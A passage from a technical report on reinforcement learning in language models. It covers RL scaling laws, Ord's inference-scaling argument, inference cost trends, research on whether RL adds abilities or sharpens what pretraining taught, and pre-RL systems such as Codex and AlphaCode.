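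A better base model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Cases like this make it hard to divide credit between training methods, because better pretraining made every hour of RL more effective.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether they could predict its results. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. They trained Scout for about 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the rest of that run from the first 16,000. Both predictions came close to the actual results. ScaleRL also had a higher ceiling, 61% on the held-out problems, than recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. Some recipes that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so a company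 that compares recipes only in short runs may choose the wrong one.

Many of the details researchers had debated, including how GRPO scales its advantages, mostly changed how fast a model approached its performance ceiling. Repeating the ScaleRL experiment three times gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other, so small differences between recipes could be due to chance.

Predicting results at two or three times the compute helps a company plan a training run, but it doesn't show what would happen with a hundred times as much. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the training data very well. The levelling-off usually appeared only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, so an early RL curve can look like a straight line on a logarithmic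 scale even if it is about to flatten. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, and those for coding and planning were less so.

Khatri and colleagues also measured progress on new problems of the kind the model had trained on. Scores on AIME rose too, but the researchers did not determine how well RL on one subject improves performance in others.

### Ord's case for longer thinking

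In October 2025 Ord published several essays arguing that most of the gains from RL came from letting models produce longer chains of thought. Unlike training, these cost money every time somebody asks a question.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called 3.6, which Ord assumed was its base. The nearly equal losses that Anthropic later published fit this assumption. On each benchmark, Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's lower score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers, which used up to 30 times as many tokens.

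| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to RL, by comparing the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its separate thinking switched off. Ord pointed out that even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the apparent gain from RL came from the extra length.

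Both columns of gains probably depended on RL, because the older model had not learned to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. Similarly, GPT-4o gained only about four points on AIME from 64 separate answers. Ord's split shows how much of the improvement disappears if the user won't pay for long answers.

Ord also argued that further RL would bring poor returns. His estimate, summarized in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), came from the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. In one, about 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from around 20% to around 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. Ord's comparisons of o1 with o3, and of o3 with GPT-5, fitted the same pattern, in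 which ten times the RL compute helped about as much as three times the inference compute.

Ord extended this to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step through inference would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord concluded from them that matching it through RL would take about a million times more RL compute. His conclusion depends on a long chain of rough estimates, and an error in any one could change it enormously.

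The data from o1 are also limited, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and each chart has only a few points. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the training cost. Better recipes can change the slope a lot. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as a recipe based on GRPO, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of RL's benefit comes through longer outputs, but it doesn't trust the figure of 10,000.

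### How much one pass or fail can teach

Ord argues that these returns are poor because RL gives a model very little information. LeCun made a similar argument with his cake analogy in 2016, and Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives Ord's calculation for language models.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, and a program then marks the answer right or wrong. If the model has a probability p of succeeding, the result carries on average

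H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is exactly 1 bit when p is 50%, which is the most a pass or fail can carry. It falls to 0.47 bits when p is 10% and to 0.08 when p is 1%, because the model will almost certainly fail and learning that it did is no surprise.

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the training run, so a million tokens of text provide about 3 million bits. Even at the 1.43 bits per token implied by GPT-3.5's loss on code, they would provide more than 1.4 million. In reinforcement learning, an agent that works through a task for a million tokens and then passes or fails gets at most 1 bit.

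Ord suspects that this makes RL narrow. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that OpenAI hadn't expected. RL can make a model very good at the tasks it practises, as it did in Go, but may teach it little else. If so, rising scores in mathematics and coding are weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than they were before 2024.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Whether the model solved a problem is always relevant to solving others like it, while much of the information in web text concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, as Ord himself points out. Feedback on a model's own attempts also addresses the mistakes it actually makes.

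R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts during RL carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, about whether its answers were correct. At 3 bits per token, its pretraining text carried around 5.5 terabytes, millions of times more. Yet RL multiplied its AIME score by five. Those bits improved its contest mathematics much more than an average bit of web text did. The model may also have learned most of the mathematics during pretraining, which left less to learn from RL.

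Developers can also give more detailed feedback, such as a score for partial success, which carries more than one bit. Ord doubts, though, that a model could use more than a few bits per attempt.

### What longer thinking costs

Even if most gains come from longer thinking, the cost can fall. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

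Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips get cheaper, developers distil large models into smaller ones, and newer models often use fewer words. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The true decline may be slower, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

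Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. When they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

That spending becomes a barrier only if it rises faster than the human cost of the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that a person also takes longer, and costs more, to do a bigger job. If a model goes from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take two, and its costs double, its cost relative to a person's is unchanged.

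Redwood Research later tested this on METR's tasks by dividing the model's estimated cost on each task by the cost of paying a person to do it. For successful attempts at tasks near the limit of each model's ability, the model typically cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend as the models improved. Redwood then counted a success only if its cost stayed under a cap. From 2024 onwards, the time horizon doubled about every three months with no cap, and almost as fast with a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost. For a task that would take a person four hours at $100 an hour, that cap is $12.50.

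Ord used METR's data to argue that the hourly cost of the best models was probably rising. He found the budget per task at which a model's time horizon stopped improving much, and divided it by the time horizon. Redwood objects that the budget has to cover the longest tasks the model can do, which are often much longer than the time horizon. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method would give it a budget of more than $10 for a time horizon of that length.

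Redwood estimated costs from token counts and list prices, and its figures may be skewed if models succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failed attempts raised the costs considerably for early reasoning models such as o1, but there was still no upward trend. The lack of a trend is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 3%.

This result is compatible with Ord's comparison of the two Claude models, because he measured the effect of spending more tokens on the same question, while Redwood Research measured costs as models moved on to longer tasks. The first reasoning models may well have got most of their gains from thinking longer, and later models may have extended the time horizon at a steady fraction of human cost. Exceptions include the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Redwood thinks probably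 used much more compute relative to human cost.

Some recent models may let companies get more from each hour of RL. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, agrees that long chains of thought, learned mainly through RLVR, were probably behind the faster progress that Epoch AI found. He adds that some recent models keep improving when they get more compute for a task than they used on any single task during training. A company could then train a model on shorter, cheaper attempts and still benefit from much longer ones when the model is in use.

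### Whether it was a one-time boost

Expanding RL at first added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. The next tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and raises the total by 82%. A third multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that, each tenfold increase in RL requires nearly ten times as much total compute. Companies could therefore increase RL much faster than their total compute for a year or two, but not indefinitely.

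On this view, progress sped up because RL was catching up with pretraining, and it should slow once RL has caught up. Some forecasters in 2025 expected the whole effect to bring future time horizons forward by less than a year.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much larger RL runs might cause a sudden leap that year. By August he saw faster progress but no very large jumps. The gain in speed was fairly modest given the large increases in RL. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term.

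nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart, also suggests a single change that reached the two companies at different times. But each company's progress continued along a steeper straight line afterwards. A boost that was already over would have left the models at a higher level and returned them to the old pace.

Growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) had slowed only slightly by mid-2026. The index rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 17 a year. It rose another 12 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 14 a year. With only three models, the difference is too small to mean much. Improvements in RL recipes and training tasks may have made up for slower growth in compute. Pretraining also began improving much faster in 2026, which could hide a decline in RL's contribution.

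## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out what prediction had taught

Progress sped up after companies began using much more reinforcement learning (RL), but the speedup doesn't show what RL taught the models. RL may have taught them to solve problems they couldn't solve before, or it may only have made them succeed more often at problems they could already solve occasionally after pretraining. If the second explanation is right, pretraining limits what RL can achieve.

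### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after RL on checkable tasks (RLVR), using hundreds of attempts at each problem. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained versions scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts grew, the original models overtook them. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

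The curves would cross if, for example, a base model had a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while an RL model always solved 80% of the problems and never solved the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The RL model is the better choice for anyone who needs one good answer. But RL has also left it unable to solve a fifth of the problems, so the base model would be better for someone who can make 64 attempts and check them automatically.

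Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school mathematics problems that a model had solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model to 23 of its 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing is a bigger worry on AIME, which several of these studies use, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 256 blind guesses, at least one would be right about 23% of the time.

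Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model would plausibly have written the RL model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured the probability that the base model gave to each token of those solutions, and found that the solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are a small sample, but the base model could also solve nearly every problem on the 2024 AIME that the RL model solved.

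In one reinforcement learning run, the share of training problems the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and all of them left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

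### What the mathematics of RL allows

The formula for the best possible result of RLHF also applies to RLVR with a drift penalty, and its derivation takes only a few lines. For a single problem, the average reward minus the penalty is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after RL, and the sums run over all possible answers. To find the best π, define

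π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the formula for J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is a standard measure of how far π is from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So J is highest when π = π*.

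When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000:

| Chance of a correct answer before RL | Chance at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% |
| 0 | 0 |

The last row sets only a weak limit. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so "never" means "very rarely", and the formula allows even very small probabilities to increase enormously. With the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the formula would multiply the odds by a number with more than 400 digits.

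In practice, the obstacle is finding the answer, because there are far too many possible answers to search blindly. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. R1-Zero made about 60 attempts per training problem on average. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 60 attempts would include a success only 0.006% of the time.

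The derivation also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Success on easier problems can therefore make the right answer to a harder one more likely before the model has ever produced it. This can help RL reach answers that were initially too rare to find by sampling.

Sharing weights can also do harm. At the ideal optimum, the chance of success rises on every problem, so pass@k should rise at every k. The drops in pass@k that Yue and colleagues found must therefore come from real training falling short of that optimum. One plausible reason is that training strengthens the first correct solutions it happens to find and neglects the others. Their comparisons used no drift penalty, but when they added a small one, it didn't protect the model's rarer solutions in that test, and pass@128 became much lower.

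### Combining skills the model already has

Other researchers found that RL-trained models could solve problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported this in *ProRL* (2025) after unusually long RL training, including on synthetic reasoning tasks where the original model did badly. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues trained models to apply one function to the result of another. For example, if g doubles the last letter of a word and f reverses the word, then f(g(cat)) is "ttac". After RL, the models could solve combinations they had not seen in training and the original model could not solve.

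RL can produce such results just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) would almost certainly all fail. If RL on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the 20-step problem about 36% of the time. Although RL has only strengthened steps the model already knew, it has added the ability to solve the whole problem.

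In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may already have seen similar combinations. To avoid this problem, they trained a small network from scratch on puzzles with rules such as "replace ae with c" and "replace bc with a". Its pretraining data showed the rules being applied only one at a time. RL then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to a given letter. A limit of 256 tokens left too little room to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

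On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts by using shortcuts it had learned, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules above. These shortcuts became more common than the original rules about 12,500 steps into RL training.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the network to imitate its own successful attempts. The network improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts.

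The shortcuts still depended heavily on pretraining. They developed reliably only when the pretraining data contained several reductions in a row, and hardly developed when the data had a similar share of reductions but fewer in succession. RL could join steps together only if the model already tended to make those steps one after another.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on simplifying logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, it solved 39 of the 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions fitted the length limit. On four harder levels of 40 problems each, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at those levels, respectively, within 16 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that neither its examples nor its RL problems had required.

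The original models failed partly because their step-by-step solutions exceeded the length limit, and they might have solved many of the same problems with a higher limit. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that RL can produce new and shorter methods, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems the original models couldn't solve step by step at any length.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

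Ordinary RL helps a model least on the problems where it most needs help, because every attempt at them fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by fine-tuning the model on a stronger model's solutions before applying RL. To choose which problems the stronger model would solve, they had the student model attempt each training problem 256 times. They picked ten problems that usually took slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just out of reach at 256. They repeated the cycle three times, each time measuring again which problems were within reach.

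They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on AIME and MATH problems. The average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

RL can't account for all of the improvement, because the teacher's solutions also contributed, though there were only a few of them. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had been trained on the outputs of a later version of DeepSeek's R1, but it scored 0% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, a test on which the first R1 scored 79.8%. Perhaps it ran out of tokens or put its answers in the wrong format. If so, part of the improvement from Cai and colleagues' method may come from fixing those problems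 rather than from making the model better at mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon could test the effect of difficulty more cleanly, because they had created all the training data for their small arithmetic models. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with RL on problems of different lengths. On problems as long as those in pretraining, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever training problems they used. On longer problems, pass@128 improved consistently when the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations. These were slightly longer than the pretraining problems, and the model could still solve some of them in 128 attempts. With well-chosen problems, RL improved pass@128 by up to 42%.

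This result fits their finding that RL transfers a skill to a new setting only after about 1% exposure in pretraining. In both cases, RL needs a few successes to build on. It can then go well beyond them, since the model also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

Mid-training can supply some of those first successes. Zhang and colleagues gave several models the same total compute after pretraining and divided it differently between mid-training and RL. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending 20% of the compute on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while spending 80% worked better on the hardest problems.

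### Chess models and the returns to RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and RL together in models trained on chess. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, much like a chain of thought. During RL, a model got a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

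Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the pretraining loss predicted puzzle scores after RL very well. At the highest reference level of RL compute, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.99, so a model with lower loss almost always finished with a higher score. Shen and colleagues summarized the pass@1 results as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here C is the amount of RL compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and f(L) is the score at C_ref for a model with pretraining loss L. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g points, where g depends on the number of weights, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

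Better pretraining therefore both raises the score at a given amount of RL and makes further RL more productive. Suppose one model scores 30% at the reference amount of RL and gains 5 points from ten times as much, while a better-pretrained model scores 40% and gains 8. Their scores rise to 35% and 48%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 13. The straight line can hold only over a limited range of RL amounts, because scores eventually level off, as they did in the ScaleRL experiments.

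The result is compatible with o3 performing much better than GPT-4o even though their losses are almost the same, because the formula compares models after the same amount of RL, and OpenAI had given o3 far more than GPT-4o.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For the model with 20 million weights, RL's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When compute was limited, more RL couldn't make up for poor pretraining. With more compute, extra pretraining brought smaller gains, and additional compute was better used for RL. By their fitted formula, the best RL share for larger models was about 20% to 28%. These percentages come from chess puzzles and measure shares of calculations, so they are a poor guide to how a company should divide its chip time.

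RL improved pass@16 much less. In all but the smallest models tested, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly after RL, and more pretraining often helped more than RL did. Shen and colleagues found out why by tracking the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model had already preferred.

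A move with a probability of 5% has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so some of the moves that RL "discovered" were ones the model could already make, but rarely did. The main scaling pattern also appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights trained mostly on mathematical text: longer pretraining led to higher scores after RL and faster improvement during it.

### What changes in the answers

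Some of the gain from RL comes from how the model lays out its answers. Du, Tang and colleagues (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied a model with 1.5 billion weights using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. A short period of RL mainly strengthened features related to layout, such as the breaks between steps and the markers around the final answer. They estimated that adding these features directly to the base model's internal activity recovered about 80% of the gain from RL.

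Most of that gain came from better formatting. When Du and colleagues counted only correct answers in the required format, the base model scored 5.0%, the RL model 17.5% and the altered base model 19.2%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Longer RL did improve reasoning somewhat. After another 2,000 steps, that share had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Du and colleagues also found 29 school mathematics problems that a related model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and on average it already solved them 23.5% of the time with a single attempt.

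Zhang, Lu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using GRPO, an RL algorithm, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). RL raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, from 10.00% to 19.32% on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics contest. The researchers then had the base model write the answers again, but wherever the two models disagreed on the most likely next token, they inserted the RL model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL. That share is uncertain because there were only 120 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 109%.

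The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so replacing four percent of the tokens meant about 250 replacements per answer. Each replacement affects what the base model writes next. The answers became almost twice as long as the base model's own, and nearly as long as the RL model's. RL had therefore changed the course of the whole solution by changing relatively few choices.

Simply imitating the RL model's habits recovered much less of the gain. The RL model began every answer with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The RL model also wrote "Wait" far more often, but inserting that word by a fixed rule cut the base model's score to 4.48%. When the base model began with "Alright" and then used its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, it scored 14.74%. The remaining gain depended on which tokens the RL model chose.

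*Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), by Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, also tests the idea that RL only sharpens the probabilities a base model already has. It tries to get the same benefit without training, using a method called power sampling. The method aims to choose whole answers with probabilities proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to a power, such as 4. With that power and only two possible answers, probabilities of 60% and 40% would become about 84% and 16%. A program can't list every possible answer, so it repeatedly rewrites parts of one and accepts or rejects each change in a way that approaches the desired probabilities. Karan and Du reported results close to those of the RL method GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

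Power sampling did worse in the tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues:

| Pass@1 for Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, most likely token each time | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| After RL | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain and did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. It also raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion, from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the original settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens, so other settings might work better.

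Power sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, while RL favours answers that earn a reward. On easy problems these are often the same answers. On a hard problem, the most likely answer may well be wrong, and power sampling then makes the model more consistently wrong. The failure on AIME suggests that RL does more than increase the model's existing confidence, even if RL starts from answers that the model could already produce.

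With more attempts, borrowing tokens also avoided much of the loss of variety that RL usually brings. These scores for all 120 AIME problems come from a separate, larger set of runs:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the RL model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have expected. The combination of the two did better than either, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. This suggests that a model can keep RL's useful choices without losing so much variety. Combining the models isn't a practical way to save computation, though, since both have to run at every step.

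### Starting RL during pretraining

If RL depends on what prediction has already taught, a model needs some prediction training first. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examined how much, using copies of a model with 1 billion weights saved during pretraining on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. Each copy was then given RL alone, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, or SFT followed by RL.

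RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18% when applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. That is a fifth of the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of that size. After about 10 billion tokens, RL alone beat SFT alone at pass@1 and matched the usual SFT followed by RL. On the harder MATH test, RL added 5 to 10 points but never matched methods that used written solutions.

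The early results were unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some RL runs produced no improvement, while others that differed only in their random seed succeeded. The team ran RL four times on these early copies and reported the best result, so the jump from 2% to 18% is what can happen with a good run. Successful and unsuccessful runs could have nearly identical rewards during training, so a company might not notice a failure until it tested the model on new problems.

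Whether SFT came first also affected whether RL widened the range of problems the model could solve. In one comparison on GSM8K, SFT raised pass@32 and the RL that followed lowered it slightly. When RL started directly from the same pretrained checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The team attributes the difference to SFT having already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left RL mainly to refine them. A finding that RL "only sharpens" existing abilities may therefore depend on the training that came just before RL.

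In these experiments, RL followed a shortened period of pretraining, so they don't show how well a model would do if developers alternated between prediction and RL throughout training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* does find RL especially useful when few written solutions are available, which would be one reason to use it earlier.

### Why small models may not settle the question

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if we consider how difficult the tasks were and how well pretraining had covered them. Yue and colleagues mainly tested mathematics and programming that pretraining covers well, while the clearest gains at large k came from tasks it had covered less. Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon produced both results from a single base model by changing the difficulty of the problems. The researchers agree that pretraining has to supply something for RL to work with,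 but disagree about how far RL can build on it.

Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights and fairly short RL runs. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger-scale RL, or tasks in which the model acts over many turns, might produce abilities that their experiments did not. In the chess study, better-pretrained models improved faster under RL, so RL could do more for large models than it did for these small ones. However, a larger base model can already solve more problems occasionally, which could leave fewer for RL to add.

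Outsiders can't run the same test on the leading models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models. The test would also be hard to run on long tasks, because 1,024 attempts at a software project that takes hours would require far more computation than 1,024 attempts at a contest problem. A base model that makes occasional mistakes at every step would almost never finish such a project, even if it could do each part. Someone who wants the project finished has little reason to care whether RL added a new ability or made existing ones reliable.

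Even the public base models are imperfect baselines for measuring what RL adds. Some had reasoning examples in their mid-training data, and their web data may include answers from models already trained with RL. A solution that appears on a base model's 200th attempt may therefore be partly a result of another model's RL.

Companies can also repeat the process by using records of one model's RL in the mid-training of the next. A solution that was extremely rare can then become common in the next starting model, which gives the next round of RL new successes to build on. The limit that Yue and colleagues measured applies to one round of RL from a fixed starting point, and it could move each time a company trains a new model on the previous model's RL solutions.

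## How far language and code models get without reinforcement learning

A model can inherit abilities from another model's reinforcement learning (RL), so the claim that a system does well "without RL" can mean several things. In the strict sense, nobody used RL anywhere in the system's history, including on any model that wrote its training data. In a looser sense, the model itself learned only by prediction, but from the outputs of a teacher model trained with RL. The claim can also refer to a search in which the model's weights stay fixed while another program scores its outputs and keeps the good ones. In that case, developers may still have used RL to train the model before the search.

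Older systems are the easiest to check for the strict sense of "without reinforcement learning", because web text since late 2022 includes a lot of writing by chatbots trained with RL.

### Codex and AlphaCode

OpenAI's Codex meets the strict definition. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) continued training GPT models with next-token prediction on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each describe a short function and include tests to check it. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

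A version called Codex-S, which also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct functions, scored 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. The second figure, pass@100, depends on having tests to pick out a working program. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program whose tokens were most probable on average under Codex-S, the score was 44.5%. So 33 of the 40 points gained by making more attempts depended on the tests.

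Codex did much worse on instructions that chained several operations together. Each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, so five more would cut it roughly a hundredfold, and Codex would often fail even with many attempts.

DeepMind's AlphaCode took repeated sampling much further. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a model pretrained on GitHub code and fine-tuned on people's submissions to programming contests. It generated up to a million programs for each new problem, and DeepMind limited itself to submitting ten. Running the programs on the examples in the problem statement eliminated about 99% of them, which could still leave thousands. A second model then generated extra test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, because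 correct programs tend to behave alike and wrong ones can differ in many ways.

These are the results for the largest model, with 41 billion weights, on problems published after its training data ended:

| Programs per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with filtering | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Solved with filtering and grouping | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

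In ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode placed around the middle of the field on average, with an estimated rating of 1,238. OpenAI's o1-preview had almost the same rating, 1,258, in 2024. AlphaCode's result, however, assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips would write programs throughout each contest. Solving a few percentage points more of the problems required ten times as many programs.

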